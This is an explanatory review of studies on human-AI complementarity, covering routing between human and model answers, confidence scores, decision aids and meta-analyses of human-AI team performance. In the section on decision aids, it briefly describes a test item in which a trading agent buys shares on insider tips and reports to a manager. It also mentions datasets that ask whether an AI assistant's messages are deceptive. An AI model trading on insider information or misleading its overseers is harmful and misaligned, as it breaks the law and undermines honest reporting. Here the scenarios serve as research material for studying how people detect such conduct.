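**Task selection** means deciding which questions to leave to the AI instead of reviewing every answer. Experiments with radiologists by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues show why this could matter, although they used an AI trained to classify chest X-rays, not a language model. In *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), Moehring says the AI was more accurate than about three-quarters of the radiologists but did not improve their accuracy on average. It made them more accurate when it was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. He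 attributes this to radiologists giving the AI too little weight and counting the same evidence from an image twice, once in their own reading and once in the AI's.

*Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a division of labour proposed by Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers. The AI would read the cases it is confident about, and clinicians would read the rest, seeing the AI's advice only when they were unsure. This requires the AI's confidence to be a reliable guide to its accuracy, but the quiz agents' stated confidence was unreliable.

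People could instead decide by subject which tasks to give the AI. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Gérard Cachon, an operations professor at Wharton, says that knowing when to give an AI a task is a separate skill from checking or fixing its work. The quiz teams showed some of this skill by muting their agents more often in rounds on music and spatial reasoning, where the agents did poorly, and letting them answer on literature and military history, where the agents did well.

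## Studies that compare human, model and combined answers item by item

Quiz teams could divide questions between people and AI by muting agents on subjects where the agents did badly. This helps only if someone can tell in advance who is more likely to be right. To find out whether that is possible, researchers give the same questions to people and to a model separately, and count how often only one of them is right. They then try to use these differences to improve accuracy. One method is a routing rule, which picks either the person's answer or the model's on each question. Another is an aid that shows people some of the model's work before they answer.

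Shi and colleagues tested both methods on their 3,957 questions, collecting 35,613 judgments from 416 people. Some questions asked whether a household robot should refuse a task, some asked whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive, and others asked which statements about a culture were true. For each question, three people answered alone, three answered with one aid, and three answered with a second aid. The most common answer in each group of three counted as the human answer.

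Unaided people scored 62.5% and Sonnet 65.3%, but choosing the correct answer whenever either gave it would have scored 78.0%. On the 3,163 questions that the researchers held back for testing, the same method would have scored 79.1% with Sonnet and people, and 74.9% with Sonnet and a second model, Gemini. Gemini was about as accurate as people on those questions, but its mistakes overlapped more with Sonnet's.

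People were especially useful for spotting unsafe tasks. On household tasks that spelled out the objects and actions, people refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that people accepted. But people were also more likely than Sonnet to refuse safe tasks.

These figures are for questions that are hard for models. Shi and colleagues kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, and they most often rejected a dataset because models already did too well on it. The model scored 95.8% on one rejected test of finding hidden flaws in computer code, so people could have added at most 4.2 percentage points.

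### Showing people the model's work

One aid listed up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason. It showed them in random order and without Sonnet's confidence, so that people would not simply pick the one with the highest confidence. The other aid used Gemini to split the question into subtasks. Gemini filled in the answers it was confident about, which people could edit, and left the rest to them. It then split the unresolved parts further or drafted a final answer for people to review.

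| Aid | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy where the model was wrong | Accuracy where the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | up 7.3 points |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | up 11.5 points |

Overall accuracy barely changed because people gained on the questions the model got right and lost on those it got wrong. The losses matter more to anyone who plans to choose between the person's answer and the model's afterwards, because choosing the person's answer improves accuracy only when the person is right and the model is wrong. Multiplying the third column by the models' error rates gives the share of such questions, which fell from 12.7% to about 7% with Sonnet's candidates and from 13.2% to about 8% with Gemini's subtasks.

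People who saw Sonnet's candidates would have been more accurate if they had copied Sonnet, which scored 67.0% alone. The groups with subtasks scored 66.5% on the test questions, compared with 64.9% for Gemini, a difference too large to attribute to chance. But the groups' score combines the votes of three people per question. Individually, people with subtasks were right about 64% of the time, slightly less often than Gemini.

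Listing several candidates rarely helped people notice when the model's top candidate was wrong, although that was its purpose. Shi and colleagues looked at cases where Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another on the list was right. Among people who picked a listed answer, only 11% chose the right one on questions about deception, and 16% on questions about which of two replies a user had preferred. Both kinds of question have two options, so guessing would have done much better. People couldn't see the ranking, so Sonnet's reasons probably made its top candidate more convincing.

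In one case, a trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips and described the tips in its report to a manager. The reference answer is that the report was not deceptive, and all three unaided people agreed. All three people who saw Sonnet's candidates called the report deceptive, but they were less confident than the unaided group.

The subtasks were meant to direct people's effort to the parts of a question where Gemini's confidence was low, but Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks on the cultural questions itself, so people mostly reviewed its work. Splitting a question into subtasks could also hide a correct answer. Gemini correctly identified a Danish film director when asked directly, but the subtasks did not show his name, and the three people who worked through them each named a different wrong director.

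These comparisons are observational, so they don't prove that the aids caused the changes. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate online studies and have no record of assigning people at random. Some groups were also small, with just 11 people giving all the unaided answers about household robots. Lower ability in the aided groups is unlikely to explain the changes, because a less able group would probably have done worse on every kind of question, and the aided groups did better where the model was right. More people in the aided groups may have consulted a chatbot of their own, which is harder to rule out because the researchers don't know who used outside help.

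Data processing can also distort such comparisons. The software that read people's answers to the cultural questions initially discarded 25.8% of the unaided answers because of their formatting, but only 0.08% of the answers from people with subtasks. Most of the apparent benefit of the subtasks on those questions came from this error, which the researchers later corrected.

### Choosing between two finished answers

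A routing rule chooses between the person's answer and the model's without trying to change how people judge. Like a person who overrides the model, it improves on the model only if it corrects more errors than it introduces. Only Sonnet was right on 15.5% of questions, and only people were right on 12.7%, so picking the person's answer on a random half of the questions would lower Sonnet's accuracy by 1.4 points. A useful rule has to identify the questions that only people get right.

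Shi and colleagues tried three kinds of rule for choosing between a person's answer and a model's. The first picked the answer with the higher confidence score. The second picked the person's answer whenever the model's confidence fell below a set level. The third used both scores to predict whether each answer was right. They tested these rules in 260 configurations, which differed in the dataset, the measure of confidence, the way of adjusting it and the pairing of people with a model. Even when they chose the best rule for each configuration after seeing the test results, the chosen rules averaged 0.3 points below the better of the person and the model.

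That comparison is demanding because the better source also varied from dataset to dataset, and a rule fitted to all of them could not identify the better one for each. The best rule for combining Sonnet with unaided people scored 68.0% across all the test questions, about a point more than Sonnet alone. Choosing perfectly between their answers would have added 12.1 points.

With Gemini, the minimum-confidence rule chose the human answer on only 54 of 3,163 questions, and the prediction rule never chose it. With Sonnet, the prediction rule chose the human answer on 83 more questions than simply comparing confidence did. Those extra choices corrected 17 errors and introduced 16.

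An earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), found an even smaller gain. The researchers collected answers from GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people to 1,886 questions on science, facts, long texts and deception. On the 952 questions used to test routing, people scored 49.9%, the model 68.9% and the best routing rules 69.3%, a lead of about four questions over the model. The researchers estimated that a study of this size had about a 5% chance of detecting such a small effect, so the result is compatible with no gain. There was also less to gain, since people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions.

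### Why confidence scores miss the errors

Routing depends on confidence scores being higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A standard test pairs a random right answer with a random wrong one and measures how often the right one has the higher score, which would be 50% by chance. The rate was 73% for Sonnet's stated confidence, 68% for Gemini's, and 64% for agreement among the three people. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the model's confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones on questions about deception.

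Calibrating a model's confidence scores doesn't necessarily help identify which answers are wrong. A model that is right on 70% of questions and reports 70% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its right and wrong answers have the same score.

Models can also be consistently wrong. Shi and colleagues asked each question five times and treated agreement between the replies as a measure of confidence. On 39 of the unsafe household tasks that people judged correctly, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times, so the rule that compared confidence kept that answer.

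Even a score that identified the model's errors perfectly might not make the pair more accurate, because people may get the same questions wrong. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini answered 37.7% of the questions on which it was least confident correctly, compared with its usual 68.9%, so low confidence was a good sign of error. But a majority vote of unaided people was correct on only 35.2% of those questions, so giving them all to people would have lowered accuracy.

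Showing people the model's two most likely answers on these questions raised individual accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, which was higher than the model's accuracy by less than one question out of 122. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the second increase could be due to chance. In the later study, people became less accurate on questions the model got wrong. That did not happen here, perhaps because people knew too little to have many right answers to give up.

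The person's advantage over an unsure model also depends on the subject. When no more than three of Sonnet's five replies agreed, only the person was right on 33 cultural questions and only Sonnet was right on 17. For reasoning questions, the counts were 11 and 17.

The content of a model's answer can be a better guide than its confidence for deciding when to use the human answer instead. Each cultural question listed several statements, usually with just one true. Where Sonnet marked more than one as true, people were right and Sonnet wrong on 96 questions, and Sonnet was right and people wrong on 23. Using the human answer in these cases would have added 73 right answers out of 1,227, or about six percentage points. The best confidence rule gained 1.5 points on the same questions. But Shi and colleagues noticed the pattern only after seeing the correct answers. Telling Sonnet that most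 questions have one true statement might also have fixed many of these errors without human help.

Patterns like this may not carry over to new questions. Shi and colleagues gave a language model written rules for deciding who should answer, based on what people had done well at in the study by Xu and colleagues. One rule was to give people the conversations that might involve emotional manipulation. Across the eight new datasets, this routing was on average about a point less accurate than the model alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

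### Weighting answers by confidence

Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, had more success with predictions about neuroscience. They used 100 real research summaries, each paired with a version in which GPT-4 had changed the results. The task was to pick the real one. Each of 171 neuroscience experts judged three pairs and rated their confidence in each choice.

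The models were three sizes of Llama 2, released in 2023. Each model's answer was the version whose wording was more predictable to it, and its confidence was the difference in predictability between the two versions. All three models were slightly more accurate than the experts.

Yáñez and colleagues combined the choices with logistic regression, a standard method for estimating probabilities. For one person and one model, the rule is

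log-odds that the first version is real = β₀ + βₕ*x*ₕ + βₘ*x*ₘ

Here *x*ₕ is the person's confidence, with a plus sign if they chose the first version and a minus sign if they chose the second, and *x*ₘ is the same for the model. The weights βₕ and βₘ are estimated from pairs whose answers are known, and are larger for a source whose confidence better predicts the correct answer. If a confident expert contributes +1.6 and a less confident model contributes −1.0, the total is +0.6, which gives the expert's choice a 65% chance of being right. Each additional person or model adds one term.

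The method requires that each member's accuracy rise with their confidence and that the members find different questions difficult. Both conditions held in this case, and adding a person improved all seven possible teams of one, two or three models, even though the person was less accurate than any of the models.

The reported P value (P < 0.0001) overstates the evidence against chance because it treats the seven teams as independent, although all seven used the same three models and the same human answers. The direction of the result is still plausible, and Yáñez and colleagues reported similar success with classifying images in a version published in 2025.

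When there are two options and β₀ is close to zero, this formula follows whichever side has the higher weighted confidence. It is then much like the rules that gained little in the later studies, so the formula alone probably doesn't explain its success. The people were experts, and the researchers chose questions and models to keep the two sides close in accuracy. They point out that a teammate who is never wrong doesn't need a team. Current models are much stronger than Llama 2.

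### Deciding which cases to automate

A routing rule chooses between existing answers, but an organisation would rather not pay people to answer questions when it will use the AI's answer anyway. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) develops a way to choose in advance which cases to automate and which to give to a person.

Suppose an AI gives a calibrated probability *x* that a statement is true. If the AI decides alone, it is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. Let *V*(*x*) be the share of statements that people classify correctly after seeing *x*. The rule is then

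automate the case if max(*x*, 1 − *x*) > *V*(*x*), and otherwise give it to a person

Automation can improve accuracy only because real people, unlike ideal reasoners, can be less accurate than the AI. The method lets researchers predict the results of many arrangements, including ones that show people only part of the AI's information, by measuring only *V*(*x*). They don't need to work out why people respond as they do.

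The predictions rest on the assumption that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. That assumption could be wrong if, for example, the statements the AI is sure about are also easier for people to judge.

Agarwal and colleagues measured *V*(*x*) by having 1,501 people each judge 30 statements based on Wikipedia. Participants could search the web, earned money for accuracy and saw the correct answer after each statement. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access.

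When GPT-4o gave a 50% probability, people were right 62% of the time, 12 percentage points more often than the AI. They did worse than the AI when its probability was below 33% or above 69%. Under the method, the AI would therefore decide those cases alone, leaving the rest to people. A second experiment with about 2,000 new participants compared five arrangements.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
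| AI alone, for comparison | 73.3% |
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People, with one of three rough probabilities | 72.5% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% |

People who saw the AI's probability for every statement were slightly less accurate than the AI alone. Dividing the statements between people and the AI was 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone, and people had to check fewer than half of them. Showing people the AI's probability on the statements they received made almost no difference, because the AI was uncertain about those statements and its probability added little information. The method's predictions were within two points of the result for all five arrangements.

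A statistical rule given both the AI's probability and the person's own estimate would have scored 75.3%, so a better way of combining the two could have added little.

Routing by confidence probably worked better here than in the other studies because people, unlike GPT-4o, could look up the facts, so they could contribute when the model was unsure. The researchers had also calibrated GPT-4o's probabilities against a database of about 42,000 statements with known answers, which an ordinary chatbot user can't do.

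In the 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimate the effect of using GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model that can search the web. Sol alone is 86.4% accurate. The best division of work would still give people 13.9% of the statements, but would raise accuracy only to a predicted 86.7%. Showing people Sol's probability and letting them make every decision would lower accuracy to 83.0%.

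Even the estimated gain of 0.3 points may be too high, because it assumes that people would do as well on the statements Sol is uncertain about as on those GPT-4o was uncertain about. Statements that leave Sol uncertain after a web search are probably hard for people too. The researchers also checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous reference answers, so a person who changed Sol's answers in those cases would not have improved them.

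### Too much faith in one's own evidence

People who can see an AI's probability and still do worse than the AI must be giving that probability too little weight relative to their own evidence. They may distrust the AI or trust themselves too much. It is impossible to tell which from their decisions alone, because the decisions depend only on the ratio of the two weights.

Agarwal and colleagues used the probabilities people reported to measure separately how people weighed the AI's probability and their own evidence. They first estimated how informative people's own evidence was, using the statements people judged without seeing the AI's probability. They then measured how strongly people's reports responded to that evidence and to the AI, compared with an ideal reasoner. In a simple version of their model of these judgments, people gave the AI 0.8 times its proper weight and their own evidence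 1.6 times.

Suppose "true" and "false" start out equally likely, the AI's evidence favours "true" by 4 to 1, and a person's own evidence favours "false" by 3 to 1. Properly weighted, the combined evidence favours "true" by 4 to 3. With the estimated weights, the AI's odds shrink to about 3 to 1 and the person's grow to nearly 6 to 1, so the person answers "false". Correcting only the weight on the AI's evidence would leave the answer at "false", while correcting only the weight on the person's own evidence would narrowly change the answer to "true".

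The full analysis led to the same conclusion. Correcting people's overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 points, out of a possible 2.2, while correcting their neglect of the AI would have added only 0.1. Their answers also showed overconfidence, even though they saw the correct answer after every statement. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true.

People also put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on statements it rated certainly true than on those it gave a 50% chance of being true. This seems to have done little harm, because the quality of their own evidence hardly changed.

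ChatBench estimated that people gave the model's evidence 0.285 of its ideal weight. That estimate attributes the whole imbalance to low trust in the model, but these results suggest that some of it could come from people's overconfidence in their own evidence. If overconfidence is the main cause, telling people that a model is reliable may not help much.

Amateurs and professionals may also underweight AI advice for different reasons. Radiologists in the earlier chest X-ray experiments gave the AI about a quarter of the weight it deserved, but they did not overrate their own readings. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs are more open to advice but overestimate themselves.

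## What pooled analyses of many studies find

The same way of combining people and AI can raise accuracy on one task and lower it on another, so no single experiment shows what usually happens. A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments, giving more weight to the more precise ones. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023.

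The search found 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified. To qualify, a paper had to describe an original experiment and report how well people and the AI each did alone and how well they did together. It also had to give the number of participants and the spread of their scores, or enough information to work these out. Many experiments had several conditions or measures, so the 74 papers yielded 370 comparisons, known as effect sizes.

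Vaccaro and colleagues compared each pair with either the person or the AI alone, whichever had the higher average score. They expressed the difference as Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two averages by the standard deviation of the scores, with a small correction for sample size. This makes results comparable across tasks with different scoring scales.

On average, the pair did worse than the better of the person and the model alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39), which would be 2.3 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10 points. The pair did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, or 6.4 points on the same test.

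Results varied widely around that average. On decision tasks scored by accuracy, the pair beat both the person alone and the AI alone in 140 of 315 comparisons (44%). Sampling error accounted for about 2% of the variation between results, so most of the rest reflects real differences between the experiments.

On average, the pair outperformed the AI alone by 0.30 standard deviations, though the interval runs from −0.03 to 0.62. This average combines large gains over weak AI systems with losses to strong ones. When the AI was better than the person, the pair performed about half a standard deviation worse than the AI alone.

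### Where pairs gained and lost

The table compares the pair with the better of the person and the AI.

| Comparisons included | Number | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Person better alone | 121 | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |
| Making decisions | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating content | 34 | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Published in 2020 | 68 | −0.56 | −0.90 to −0.21 |
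| Published in 2021 | 107 | −0.47 | −0.76 to −0.18 |
| Published in 2022 | 130 | +0.01 | −0.39 to 0.42 |
| Published in 2023 | 65 | +0.11 | −0.21 to 0.44 |

The overall loss depends heavily on the mix of experiments. The AI outperformed the human in two-thirds of the comparisons. If each had done better in half of them, the average would have been close to zero (about −0.04).

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that pairs do better at creating content because the work combines insight, which people can supply, with routine drafting, which AI does well. But only 34 comparisons involved creating content, and their average gain could be due to chance. The AI systems may also have been weaker at these tasks, since pairs beat the AI alone by 1.07 when creating content but by only 0.22 when making decisions. The difference between task types may therefore partly reflect whether the person or the AI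 was stronger.

The number of possible answers raises the same problem. Pairs did much worse on tasks with two possible answers (−0.53) than on tasks with several categories (+0.11). Compared with the AI alone, they did slightly worse on the two-answer tasks and better by 0.87 on the others, which suggests that people had more to contribute when there were several categories.

Explanations, confidence scores and expert participants made no significant difference. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the work between people and the AI in advance. In one, by Hemmer and colleagues (2023), an AI classified the images on which its estimated confidence was higher than a person's, and people classified the rest. Together they were right 84% of the time, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI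 alone.

### Why pairs lose when the AI is stronger

Vaccaro and colleagues propose that people who are bad at a task are also bad at judging when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with two tasks. On the fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI alone scored 73%, and the pair scored 69%. On the bird pictures, people alone scored 81% and the pair scored 90%, which was better than either people or the AI alone. Thomas Malone, one of the researchers, says in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that people who outperform an AI are probably also better than it at knowing which of the two to trust.

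Arithmetic alone can produce the same pattern, without any difference in judgment. Suppose people and an AI make independent errors on two-option questions, and when they disagree, people adopt the AI's answer 60% of the time if it is right and 20% if it is wrong.

| Accuracy alone | Only the AI is right | Only the person is right | Pair's accuracy | Compared with the better party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
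| Person 80%, AI 60% | 12% | 32% | 80.8% | +0.8 points |
| Person 60%, AI 80% | 32% | 12% | 76.8% | −3.2 points |
| Person 60%, AI 95% | 38% | 3% | 82.2% | −12.8 points |

These people are equally good at telling right advice from wrong in all three cases, but they favor their own answers. This lowers accuracy a little when they are usually right and a lot when the AI is usually right. The break-even condition explains this, because even perfect judgment would add only three points with the 95% AI, while each rejection of correct advice lowers the pair's accuracy.

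Real people may well lean toward under-reliance too. Gor and colleagues cite a systematic review by Hemmer and colleagues (2025), which found under-reliance to be more common than over-reliance. The losses to stronger AI systems are therefore weak evidence that people who are bad at a task are also bad at judging advice about it.

The hotel reviews and bird pictures provide better evidence, because the AI was equally accurate on both. If its errors were independent of people's, and the pair was right whenever both were right and wrong whenever both were wrong, then when only one was right, people chose the right answer about 60% of the time on the reviews and 86% on the birds. To match whichever was more accurate alone, the person or the AI, they needed about 69% on the reviews and 61% on the birds. Different assumptions about shared errors change these figures, but people nearly always turn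 out to be better at choosing the right answer on the birds.

This doesn't show that skill at the task caused the better judgment. Someone who doubts the AI's answer about a bird can look at the picture again, but a hotel review may contain little to check.

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) analysed seven clinical case studies and described a "dominance trap", in which people correct an AI less when it has a large advantage over them. The example above holds the correction rate fixed. If people instead corrected a smaller share of the AI's errors as it improved, they would lose some of the few gains still available, though they might also reject fewer right answers.

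### Feedback and explanations

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the 2024 results are pessimistic because most experiments gave people little chance to learn. They went back to all 74 papers and recorded, among other features, whether participants had practice rounds and were told the correct answer. A typical experiment had one session, no practice and about 30 questions. Only ten of the 74 studies gave feedback on answers, though these supplied 98 of the 370 comparisons.

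They then estimated how the pair performed compared with the better of the two alone, with and without feedback. Under their statistical model, each 95% interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value.

| Comparisons included | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
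| Explanations with feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Overall, studies with feedback did better by 0.34, but the interval (−0.01 to 0.69) includes zero. Among studies that showed people explanations, the difference was 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Studies without explanations showed no sign that feedback mattered. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can find out whether the AI was right, and so learn which explanations to believe.

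Only 24 comparisons included both explanations and feedback, and their average gain could be zero. The clearest result in the table is the loss when people saw explanations but got no feedback.

None of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, so the ones that provided it may have differed in other ways that helped the pair. For example, similar accuracy between the person and the AI favours the pair with or without feedback. Three of the 14 tasks with feedback came from the experiments on book reviews, beer reviews and law school questions, where the AI was deliberately chosen to be about as accurate as people.

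Berger and colleagues tried to rule out such explanations by repeating the analysis, adding one other study characteristic at a time. The effects kept the same direction in all 12 versions. But adjusting for which party was stronger doesn't account for how much stronger it was, and adding one characteristic at a time can't remove the effect of several acting together. The quiz tournaments have the same limitation, since the teams both got feedback and had two agents to choose from.

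Evidence from within studies avoids some of these problems. In three datasets that recorded each answer, Berger and colleagues found that people moved towards a better-performing AI over time only when they had informative signals about it. Most studies report only an average over all questions, including those people answered before they had learned anything, so they may understate the eventual effect of feedback.

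### Do the results hold for language models?

The 2024 analysis covered mostly classifiers and other systems that don't generate text, so it provides little direct evidence about chatbots. In its results by year, the losses of 2020 and 2021 had disappeared by 2022, but the intervals for 2022 and 2023 are wide enough to include a sizeable gain or loss, and both the tasks and the AI changed from year to year.

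A newer analysis covers only generative AI, which includes image generators as well as language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set. Pairs did better than people alone by 0.53. They did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.35 (95% interval −0.52 to −0.18).

The shortfall therefore isn't limited to older classifiers. Its size is less certain, because only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone, and these provided 171 comparisons. When the researchers removed eight experiments with unusual results, the shortfall shrank to 0.20 but remained statistically significant (p = .004).

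AI agents did most of the work for this analysis and will keep adding new papers. GPT-6.1 Sol screened the abstracts, and GPT-6 Astra read the papers and extracted the numbers. Claude Fable 5.1 rechecked a random sample of 30 papers from each stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions about full papers, and found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers also checked 30 papers per stage themselves, but they caution that these samples were small and that different models may make the same mistakes.

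As in 2024, AI improved people's performance most where the AI alone outperformed people alone. Pairs also did better, by both standards, when people and AI handled different parts of the task (p = .031 against the better of the two alone). Explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone (p = .002), but that could mean that people followed a good AI more often. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat the differences as ideas for future experiments.

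The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which rules out many recent experiments. Peer review also takes time, so the models in these papers are probably well behind current ones.

### What an average leaves out

Both pooled averages come from tasks researchers chose to study, which aren't a random sample of the questions people ask a chatbot. Comparing the pair with the better of the person and the AI also requires a task that each can attempt alone. These comparisons therefore leave out work that neither could do without the other, where combining them might help most.

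The 2026 analysis also combines speed, accuracy and creative quality on one scale, so its −0.35 can't be converted into a number of wrong answers. Riedl and Weidmann point out that comparing average performance with and without AI can't explain why a pair does well.

Errors can also differ in how much harm they do. In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* for the 2024 paper, one reviewer argued that either the person or the AI usually dominates a task, so working together is unlikely to raise average performance. In the reviewer's view, organisations keep people involved in high-stakes decisions to guard against rare failures.

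Suppose an AI makes ten errors in 1,000 cases, two of them serious. A human checker catches both serious errors but introduces ten minor ones. Accuracy falls from 99.0% to 98.2%, so the pair is counted as worse than the AI alone. But if a serious error does 20 times as much harm as a minor one, the total harm falls from 48 units to 18.

Vaccaro and colleagues replied that many experiments had found pairs that did better than either member alone, but they accepted the point about rare errors. They suggested that researchers score pairs by the expected harm from their mistakes.
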